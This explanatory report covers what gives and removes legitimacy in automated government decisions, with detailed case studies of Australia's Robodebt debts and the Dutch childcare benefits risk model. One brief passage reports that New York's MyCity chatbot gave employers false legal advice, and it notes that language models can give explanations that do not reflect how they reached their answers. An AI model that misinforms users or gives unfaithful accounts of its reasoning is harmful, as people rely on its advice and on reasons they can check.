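# When algorithms make public decisions: what gives and removes legitimacy

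## What makes an automated public decision legitimate?

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make all or a substantial part of a decision about a person. Public bodies use it to pay benefits, raise debts against people, choose whose claims to investigate for fraud, set hours of home care, and estimate for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. For a 2020 report, David Engstrom and colleagues canvassed 142 US federal agencies and found that 64 were planning, piloting or using some form of artificial intelligence (cited in Calo and Citron, 2021, *The Automated Administrative State*).

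Legitimacy is the rightfulness of a public body's claim to decide and to have its decision obeyed. A decision has legality if the office stayed within its powers and followed the procedure set by law. It has acceptance if people regard it as rightful. A survey can measure acceptance, but people can be mistaken about whether a decision is rightful. A decision can have either legality or acceptance without the other. For example, a tax office might send a woman a correctly calculated bill that the statute permits, and she resents paying it. A welfare office might send her neighbour a debt notice calculated by a method that no statute allows, and he pays without complaint because he assumes the computer is right.

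Philosophers distinguish "descriptive" legitimacy, which is whether people accept a power as rightful, from "normative" legitimacy, which is whether it is rightful. Much writing about algorithms confuses the two, as Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about whether it is rightful, not about public opinion. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, deliberately uses the descriptive sense, defining legitimacy as the widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. This belief is worth studying because voluntary compliance and durable policy depend on it, but it is a poor guide to whether an automated decision was rightful. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people stop questioning institutions they deal with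 every day, that computed results look objective, and that vendors often keep the workings of their systems secret. Someone can therefore pay an unlawful debt without being able to know that it is unlawful.

### Authority, procedure and results

Political scientists usually distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), separated citizens' say in decisions (input legitimacy) from the results government delivers (output legitimacy). Vivien Schmidt later added the process between them (throughput legitimacy). *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) describes input legitimacy as responsiveness to citizens' concerns, throughput legitimacy as effective and transparent procedures, and output legitimacy as good performance.

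Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens (2021), in *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur* ("The legitimacy of algorithmic government"), apply this scheme to algorithms. Input legitimacy depends on how well democratic processes have translated citizens' preferences into the system's design and use. A fraud score that a parliament has debated has more of it than one that a procurement office simply bought. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the system follows clear legal rules in reaching its results, and whether anyone can check that it does. Output legitimacy depends on whether the results serve values that citizens hold important; Scharpf's own example was the European Union's contribution to peace and security. A system may meet only some of these criteria; Meijer and colleagues note that a highly effective one may still fail basic standards of fair dealing.

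Scholars disagree about whether good results can make up for missing authority. Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, separate who holds a power from how they use it and for what ends, and they treat only the first as a matter of legitimacy. On this view, someone who is excellent at judging flight risk still has no power to set bail unless they have been given it, and an agency can't cite a system's accuracy as proof of its authority to use it. A broader usage, which also counts how power is used and for what ends, seems closer to how people argue over these systems, since they object to secrecy and arbitrary methods as readily as to missing powers. In practice, defenders of an automated system appeal to some mixture of legal authority, explanation and a chance to challenge, human review, accuracy, and public acceptance. Public acceptance is better read as evidence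 about the others than as a separate source of legitimacy.

Whether people accept a decision depends partly on how it was made. The American psychologist Tom Tyler found that people comply with authorities largely because they regard them and their procedures as proper, not only because the outcomes suit them. Abiri applies this to automation, arguing that people more readily accept even an unfavourable decision when the authority gives reasons they can follow, lets them have their say, and treats them neutrally and with respect. An accurate result without reasons can therefore look arbitrary. But Tyler's finding concerns what people believe, and a courteous, well-explained procedure could lead them to accept a wrong decision. Whether the finding also holds when a machine decides is a question for experiments.

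### From statute to letter

An automated decision usually starts from a written rule in a statute or policy. Programmers turn the rule into code, which takes in data about a person and produces an amount, a category or a score. An official may look at this output before the agency sends the person a letter. An error at any of these steps can make the result depart from the rule. An unauthorised choice, in which someone without the power to make policy settles a question the rule left open, is harder to spot because the software still runs as its makers intended.

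Legal requirements are often ambiguous, and programmers who translate a vague policy into code may make their own judgement calls, in effect taking over the authority to define it, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*. Colorado's benefits system ran on more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. According to Calo and Citron, it ended the Medicaid cover of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised, and it refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which broke Colorado law.

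Errors can also come from how data are matched and recorded. Michigan wrongly cut off food assistance to more than 20,000 people because of crude data matching, and the US No-Fly List flagged toddlers and military veterans, partly because its matching could not tell similar names apart. A form can also have no place for an important fact. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an assessor who visited an amputee applying for home care and recorded, correctly, that he had no foot problems.

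Later in the process, somebody has to decide what the output will trigger, such as how high a score must be to count as "high risk". That is a choice about how many innocent people to bother, though it can look like a technical setting. The official who receives the output may defer to it out of habit. The person affected by the decision may be given no reasons for it, and older benefits systems often kept no audit trail from which anyone could reconstruct the reasons.

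Several of these faults occurred together in Arkansas, where the amputee lived. Until 2016, nurses there interviewed disabled Medicaid recipients, filled in a 286-question survey and set their weekly hours of home care, up to 56. The state's Department of Human Services then began using an algorithm to set the hours, expecting it to cost less and be impartial. The software sorted people into tiers, and nobody could move a person to another tier even if that person's needs changed. Calo and Citron report that nearly half of the recipients were worse off, and that some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, a toilet or medicine. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked and had failed to detect errors that the recipients' lawyers found. The Arkansas Supreme Court held in 2017 that the department had probably failed to give proper public notice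 when it adopted the system, so its authority to make the change was in doubt, as well as the system's calculations.

Nurses make mistakes too, and may disagree with one another about the same patient. Software removes that inconsistency, but a wrong line of code affects every case it applies to. Vetting the software once takes a lot of work, but it benefits every later decision.

### Kinds of system

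How much people can see of the way a decision is made depends on the type of system. A rule-based system applies conditions and formulas that people wrote, and does not learn from data. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) calls such systems "hand-coded" and gives Florida's benefits platform, ACCESS, as an example. Anyone with the code can in principle read the rules, but when thousands of them interact, they can be too complex for anyone to follow. Even a simple rule can do harm that its wording does not reveal. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after six months out of work may deny it to women on maternity leave.

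Other systems learn their rule from past data, and sometimes an expert can still read it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect using logistic regression, a statistical formula that gives each factor a weight an auditor can look up. A deep neural network has nothing comparable to look up, so auditors have to test its behaviour from outside. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also distinguish systems that learn to copy judgements people used to make, as when software grades essays the way teachers did, from systems that find whatever patterns predict an outcome and turn those into the rule. This distinction bears on authority because, in the second case, no legislature or agency wrote or debated the rule.

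A risk score is a number, usually derived from past cases, that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or file an incorrect claim. The term covers scores produced by any method, from a readable formula to an opaque neural network.

Developers train language models, the technology behind chatbots, on large amounts of general text, and others then adapt them to many tasks. A public body that uses one typically controls neither the training nor the data. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to guide business owners through regulations, but it wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model can also produce a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, which is a problem for any procedure that depends on giving reasons. When developers let a language model use other software and carry out a series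 of steps by itself, it becomes an agentic system. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, along these lines.

Findings about one kind of system do not automatically hold for another, and researchers have been careless about this. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 widely cited papers on AI in government. In 31% of them, the kind of system used to motivate the work differed from the kind studied, and in 41% the conclusions were broader than a study of that system could support.

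Systems also differ in what the official does with the output. In decision support, an official must weigh the output and may depart from it, as when Dutch probation officers use the OxRec tool to advise judges on the risk of reoffending. A system decides when its output takes effect without anyone weighing it, as happens with many Dutch traffic fines. A system labelled decision support becomes one that decides if the official has no time, information or inclination to disagree, whatever the manual requires.

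### What an agency gives up

Calo and Citron, two American law professors, ask whether automation undermines the reason for having agencies at all. They think critics of automation have focused too narrowly, since most ask how to restore particular safeguards, such as notice and a hearing, once a machine has replaced a person.

Their argument starts from an oddity of American government. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, yet agencies make rules, enforce them and judge disputes under them. The standard justification is that the world is too complicated for a legislature to run directly. In the Supreme Court's words from 1989, Congress "simply cannot do its job absent an ability to delegate power". Agencies merit this power because they build up expertise, respond quickly to change and exercise discretion, the legal power to choose among outcomes after weighing a person's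 circumstances. They argue that an agency gives up these qualities when it buys a system that it does not understand and that leaves no room for individual circumstances. In a footnote, they ask why a Congress that favoured automation would not hire the software company itself.

The evidence for this argument is limited. It comes mostly from lawsuits against state agencies, while the constitutional theory concerns federal ones, and Calo and Citron concede that they assume the two are alike. Lawsuits also overrepresent failures, since people tend to sue when something has gone wrong. Part of the legal background has also changed, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, though the practical case for delegation does not depend on that doctrine.

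There are also objections of principle. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that a machine-learning system must have a stated goal, which supplies the guiding principle that the Constitution requires of a delegation, and that an algorithm has no self-interest to pursue. Calo and Citron reply that Coglianese and Lehr satisfy the legal test but overlook its purpose. Coglianese has also argued that algorithms may prove more accurate than officials and more faithful agents of democratic institutions, though with some loss of empathy. Stone and Mittelstadt object from the other side that expertise never entitled anyone to rule, and they count Calo and Citron among those who confuse expertise with the right to rule. That criticism seems too quick, because Calo and Citron claim that expertise was a condition of a particular grant of power. A body that stops meeting that condition has a problem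 whatever one thinks of experts in general.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) raises a more radical doubt, arguing that standards designed for human rulers apply with less force to algorithms. This may matter a good deal if machines ever govern by themselves. For now, a department or court still issues the decision, so the standards can be applied to that institution.

Calo and Citron want agencies to adopt a tool only where it strengthens expertise and responsiveness. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, cover a wider range of problems, identifying six threats to legitimacy and no single remedy. The Dutch article they wrote with Mark Bovens a year earlier groups the threats in pairs and gives a response to each.

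| Kind of legitimacy | Threat | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Elected representatives lose control, because developers make political choices or vendors keep the workings secret | Expert support for parliaments; no commercial system whose workings are unclear |
| Input | Citizens have no direct say, because officials treat design as a technical matter | Public participation in design and monitoring |
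| Throughput | The system breaches privacy or mistranslates legal requirements | A legal test before use, with an outside supervisor |
| Throughput | Checks and balances fail, because nobody can see the rules or say who is responsible | Transparency; a clear allocation of responsibilities |
| Output | The system costs a great deal and achieves little, or its effects drift over time | Mandatory cost-benefit analysis; periodic audits |
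| Output | The system produces bias or removes human contact | Impact assessments; a right to reach a person who can reconsider |

Meijer and colleagues had machine learning in mind, but most of these threats can arise without it. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income, a calculation simple enough to do by hand, and used the result to raise welfare debts that the law did not allow. The Dutch tax authority used a risk score that learned from past cases to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, under rules so harsh that thousands of families ended up with debts they could not pay. In the United States, some judges receive a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, as advice before they pass sentence, although its vendor has never disclosed the full calculation.

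## How did Robodebt raise unlawful debts for four years?

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, compared the earnings people had reported to it with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the department's computers calculated a debt. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on this calculation. By then it had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment on their class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021).

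Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated the scheme through a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia. The commission heard 115 witnesses, obtained more than 958,000 documents and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the report's overview, which describes the method and the warnings in detail.

### Income averaging

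People on Australian benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and Centrelink adjusts each payment accordingly. The tax office had much less detail about when people earned their money. An employer gave it a total and the period in which the person had earned it, which could be as long as the whole financial year.

Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging the total their employer had reported. The department first wrote to the person about the mismatch and told them to explain it online. If they did not reply, agreed that the employer's total was right, or could not show otherwise, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, dividing by 26 for a full year. It then recalculated the person's benefit for each fortnight using this average and treated anything paid above the new amount as an overpayment. The department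 could add a 10 per cent penalty and collect the debt from current benefits, through debt collectors or out of a tax refund.

In a simplified example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. She reports this truthfully. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$13,000 that year, which averages A$500 a fortnight. In this example, income above A$150 a fortnight cuts the benefit by 50 cents in the dollar.

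| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$1,000 | Nothing |
| What averaging assigns | A$500 | A$500 |
| Supposed overpayment each fortnight | None, as she received no benefit | (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayments come to A$2,275, and a 10 per cent penalty would add A$227.50. She owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never varies. If the woman had earned A$500 in all 26 fortnights, her own reports would have matched the averaged figures. But many people claim benefits because their work is casual or has stopped, and Murphy thought this should have been obvious to the minister and senior officials. Even people who replied promptly and honestly could be harmed. Some logged on, saw a correct annual total and confirmed it, but nobody warned them that the system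 would then average it.

### The checks it replaced

For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers selected about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if the figures still did not match, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. They sometimes averaged income, and the person often agreed that the result matched what they had earned.

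Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the person disproved it. In a case study of the scheme, Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) describe recipients having to "prosecute their innocence" with documents from years earlier. The department went back about five years, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some people did not want to ask a former boss for help or reveal that they had been on benefits.

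Many people did not know they had anything to disprove. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, which were often out of date, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Officials also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online system. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

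Robodebt was attractive because it could process far more cases than officers could. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken officers more than 43 years at the old pace. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the forecast depended on keeping staff out of the process.

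### Why an average could not prove a debt

The Social Security Act 1991 ties a person's benefit to their actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. A yearly average is no evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless there is reason to think their pay was steady.

In 2021, Murphy declared debt decisions invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government had assumed, only from averaged tax data, that the person earned more than they reported. An average could still support a debt if there was other evidence, such as signs of a constant wage.

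Officials defended averaging as a last resort, for use only when a person had not provided better evidence when given the chance. That defence has some appeal because agencies often have to decide on thin evidence, but a person's failure to respond did not show what they had earned in a given fortnight, and the department could have asked the employer. The penalty had even less support, because it required a finding that the person had failed to report a change in income, and officials inferred that failure from the same average. The letters also lacked the legal force that their wording implied. They read "You need to tell us", but the department had not issued them under any of the provisions that let it demand information.

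### Who knew, and when

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that the law based payments on actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 Human Services sent ministers a briefing on the plan, which recorded Social Services' advice that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary legal change.

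By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. Its drafters had left out any mention of averaging and falsely wrote that the way of assessing income would not change. The number of planned reviews was the same, and the forecast savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion, so the Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed enough to make new legislation unnecessary. To make the plan lawful, Parliament would have had to change the terms of benefits that people had received years earlier, which the Commission thought both Parliament and the public would have resisted.

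In September 2016 the government went from a trial of around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to tell the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts. The press reported on families who received debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. Ministers instead attacked the people who complained and insisted that the system had not changed. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who approved averaging "as a last resort" without citing any statute or case.

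In August 2018 Clayton Utz, an outside law firm, told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit it to determine benefits by averaging employers' figures. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The government continued to raise debts based on averaging for another 15 months.

### The tribunal and the Ombudsman

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed officials' decisions. They first had to work out what the department had done, and its documents made that almost impossible. Some managed it, and tribunal members set aside a number of debts because average income alone could not prove that a person owed money.

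Human Services applied each ruling only to the person who had won it and kept averaging everyone else's income. The rulings came from the tribunal's first tier, which did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the issue public, but the department did not appeal. It also did not send the rulings to Social Services, which could have changed the policy, although the two departments' own arrangements required it to. The head of Social Services had a statutory duty to pay due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran Human Services' internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes Murphy, who later wrote that the government could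 have spared people much hardship if it had either heeded the rulings or appealed to a court.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme in early 2017. Social Services gave him the new opinion in favour of averaging but not the 2014 advice against it. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over but falsely told him that Human Services had later addressed the concern by letting people correct the tax data. The plan had included those corrections from the start.

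The Ombudsman accepted this material, though it was unconvincing. His April 2017 report listed many technical and service problems but did not ask whether the law allowed averaging. It concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available and that the system's rules reflected the legal requirements. Human Services staff had contributed heavily to the text. For the next two years, ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but the department persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 report.

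### Amato, Prygodicz and the Royal Commission

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The first was Madeleine Masterton, whose income had varied. In March, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. It then sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady pay.

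Deanna Amato's case ended the practice. Centrelink had averaged her 2012 income over 26 fortnights and claimed she owed A$2,754. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) reports that Centrelink wrote to her at an old address, then took her tax refund before she knew of any debt. The government conceded days before the hearing, and the court made orders agreed by both sides. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the concession also covered the 10 per cent penalty and the seizure of the refund. Shortly before the orders, on 19 November 2019, the government had announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax data.

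On the day of that announcement, Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action to recover the money people had paid, plus damages. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose the claim for repayment, and the government promised refunds. It settled the rest that November, on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, came to A$112 million including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes it as interest for certain members of the group. *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021) reports that almost a third of the group received no payment.

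Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. Two years later the Royal Commission, which had far more documents, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of legal foundation from coming to light. It also blamed haste, indifference to the effect on recipients, and public servants' eagerness to please ministers who wanted savings.

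The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address particular failures. It proposed that every new policy put to Cabinet should state whether it needs legislation and include any legal advice on the point. It also recommended publishing important first-tier tribunal decisions on social security and giving departments a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. For automation, it recommended a consistent legal framework with a clear route to review, plain explanations of how systems work, and access to business rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. Australia has still not finished the legal framework.

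Holmes warned that such reforms depend on the will of the government of the day. She urged politicians to stop setting taxpayers against welfare recipients, noting that the evidence showed very little welfare fraud. The legal scholar Terry Carney, whose article on averaging had influenced a tribunal ruling in 2018, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of schemes like Robodebt.

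### Counting the people and the money

Published figures for Robodebt vary widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Mismatches in the original plan, before any finding of a debt |
| More than 500,000 people | "Victims" in a government statement of July 2023 |
| About 433,000 people | Those from whom the government claimed debts based on averaging |
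| About 381,000 people | Those from whom it collected money |
| About 125,000 people | Those who registered for compensation under the 2026 settlement |
| A$1.763 billion | Debts the government unlawfully claimed |
| A$1.751 billion | Debts it cancelled, by the Royal Commission's figures |
| A$751 million | Money it collected |
| A$746 million | Money it refunded, by the Royal Commission's figures |

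The count of 500,000 victims comes from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which does not define "victim". The courts' figure of 433,000 is safer for unlawful debts. The A$1.751 billion must include debts people had already paid, because adding the refunds to it would give far more than the government ever claimed.

Much of the reported cost of Robodebt to the government is money that nobody owed it. The New Daily (2023) reports a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, but most of that sum was refunds and cancelled debts rather than compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements.

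### The 2026 settlement and individual accountability

The Royal Commission's evidence led members of the class action to seek to appeal against their 2021 settlement. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation (Robbie, 2025, *'Largest class action settlement in Australian history' poised for approval*). The new claim was for misfeasance in public office, which requires officials to have known they were acting unlawfully or to have been recklessly indifferent to it. The government settled before any court tried the claim.

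Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026, setting aside the 2021 orders with both sides' consent. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". In addition to compensation, the government must pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments, which brings the package to A$548.5 million. Beach awarded A$35 million of the compensation to Omni Bridgeway, the company that financed the litigation. If all 125,000 registered claimants qualify, the rest averages about A$3,500 each. People who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone in the group can also claim. Any money left over goes back to the government.

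He ordered the government to transfer the A$475 million to the settlement's administrator within ten business days. In August the funder took a dispute over its own payout to an appeals court (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September Parliament passed a bill to exempt the compensation from tax and from benefit income tests. Without the exemption, the compensation could have reduced the benefits that some recipients still depend on.

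Individuals have faced few consequences. The Royal Commission referred Morrison and five senior public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate and began only in April 2025. In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

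The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison and the other three. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to see that the advice was misleading, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in criminal courts and the remaining evidence was too weak. The attorney-general then told Parliament that all the investigations arising from the Royal Commission had finished. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, had agreed to a payment plan, but Centrelink still took A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

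### Automation or policy?

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) blames the automation in its title, and the Royal Commission's chapter on automation gives this view some support. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of business rules that were "extremely rigid" and could not depart from set actions. The software also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and when it failed to match an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice. Nobody had tested its screens on users before the launch.

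Averaging would have been unlawful even without those faults. A flawless program would still have charged the woman in the example A$2,275. In 2015, before the online system took over, department staff ran a version of the scheme manually, and they too relied on employers' figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. After the online system failed, the department brought in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, but it kept raising unlawful debts. This evidence favours the other reading, that Robodebt was an unlawful policy which automation made easy to apply at scale.

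Automation made the policy look cheap, which was enough to get it through Cabinet. But the savings never reached the forecast, and Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies at A$971 million. Automation also removed an unrecognised safeguard. An officer who has to speak to each person before raising a debt will soon hear from someone who worked for only half the year, but the Robodebt letters did not include a phone number.

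Bringing back staff checks would have caught some of these errors, but only if staff had the authority to reject an average. Software that used actual fortnightly pay records could have been lawful with hardly any staff. An Act of Parliament authorising averaging might have made the debts lawful, but the woman in the example would still have had to repay A$2,275 that she was entitled to when she received it.

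## What part did the algorithm play in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software picked some of the claims for officials to check, and the officials then decided what parents had to repay. Robodebt's software, by contrast, calculated the debts. For years the Dutch tax authority's benefits office treated thousands of parents as fraudsters without good reason. It stopped their childcare allowance and reclaimed everything they had received, sometimes more than €100,000. The affair became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

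The Dutch state pays between a third and 96 per cent of a family's childcare costs, with the largest share going to families with the lowest incomes. It pays in advance, based on details that parents supply, and settles the account after the year ends. Poorer parents therefore have the most to repay if something goes wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how enforcement grew harsher from 2011. Pressure for tougher enforcement increased when the public learned that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

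Accounts of the scandal often run four things together.

| | What it was | How parents came into it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | A score ranking claims by their risk of error, in use from April 2013 to November 2019 | Software selected a claim, and an official checked it |
| CAF | A fraud team, set up in 2013, that investigated whole childcare agencies | Officials acted on tips about an agency |
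| FSV | A register of suspected fraud that worked as a blacklist, closed in February 2020 | Officials recorded a suspicion, often without verifying it |
| All-or-nothing rule | A reading of the law under which a small fault cancelled the whole allowance, abandoned in October 2019 | Officials found a fault in the claim |

### How the model scored a claim

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how the model worked. Benefits office staff built it in 2013 for childcare and rent allowance. They gave it thousands of claims that officials had already checked and marked as correct or incorrect, and it calculated which facts tended to go with errors. These indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home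 and childcare. Indicators that separated incorrect claims from correct ones more sharply carried more weight. A small personal contribution to the childcare bill was often a strong indicator, and the poorest parents pay the smallest contributions.

Each month, before payments went out, the model scored every new or amended claim from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, so a parent's chance of a check depended partly on staffing. Over its lifetime, the model selected about 26,000 childcare claims for checking, or about 325 a month.

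One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it scored Dutch citizens with a second nationality like other Dutch citizens. Nationality alone could not bring a claim to the top. Staff had included the indicator partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes on their claims. A deputy ombudsman questioned it in 2013 and concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in effect. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, before anyone had ruled it unlawful, because it no longer helped to predict errors.

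A second indicator, also related to origin, measured how long a person had held a Dutch citizen service number. According to the office's documentation, its purpose was to find out how long the person had been in the country. The ministry drew parliament's attention to this indicator only in April 2022, in another *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). According to that letter, single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality made up a larger share of those whom officials had checked than of everyone receiving the benefits.

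Some of this imbalance reflects who receives large allowances. But the model also learned from the results of checks it had prompted. If officials check single parents more often, they will find more of their errors, and the next version of the model will be more likely to select single parents. The Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), found that this happened and that the office made no statistical correction for it. The same process also reduced the weight of the nationality indicator over the years, because officials kept checking foreign nationals' claims and finding them correct.

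### From a flag to a repayment demand

If a claim got a high score, a new applicant received nothing until an official had checked it, which sometimes took months. People who already had an allowance kept receiving the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. Amnesty describes being selected for a check as having payments suspended, which fits only the new applicants.

The official did not know the score or why the model had selected the claim. This secrecy could be defended, because someone who sees a score of 0.95 may go looking for a fault. But it also kept the official from recognising when the model had selected a claim because of something harmless, and from telling the parent what needed clearing up. The file did show the applicant's nationality, which can affect the right to benefits.

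An invented example, using the rules of the time, shows how a family could face a demand for repayment. A single mother has childcare costs of €1,000 a month. The state gives her 96 per cent of that, €960, and she pays the other €40. By the end of September she has received €8,640. She then takes on more work and asks for a larger allowance. Her income is low, she has no partner and she is not a Dutch national, and together these give her amended claim a high risk score.

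An official writes to ask for her contract, invoices and proof of payment. If she does not reply, or the office loses her papers, it can stop the allowance. Suppose she sends everything, and the official notices that she missed her €40 contribution in March. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she has no right to any allowance, and the office demands that she repay the whole €8,640. If the allowance had instead covered 96 per cent of the costs she actually paid, she would owe €38.40.

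In some periods the office automatically recorded "intent or gross negligence" against people whose debts exceeded a certain amount, which Amnesty puts at €3,000 for parents already marked as fraudsters. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments, and many had their wages or household goods seized. The office applied the label after 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare selections, or 12 per cent.

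Real demands could be far larger than the one in the example. In *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024), Michiel van Nispen, who chaired the 2024 inquiry, quoted a mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares. She said she had always had a smile on her face until the tax authority wrote telling her to repay €125,000. The benefits office knows whose claims the model selected, but says it cannot reconstruct whether each selection was justified.

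### CAF 11 and the blacklist

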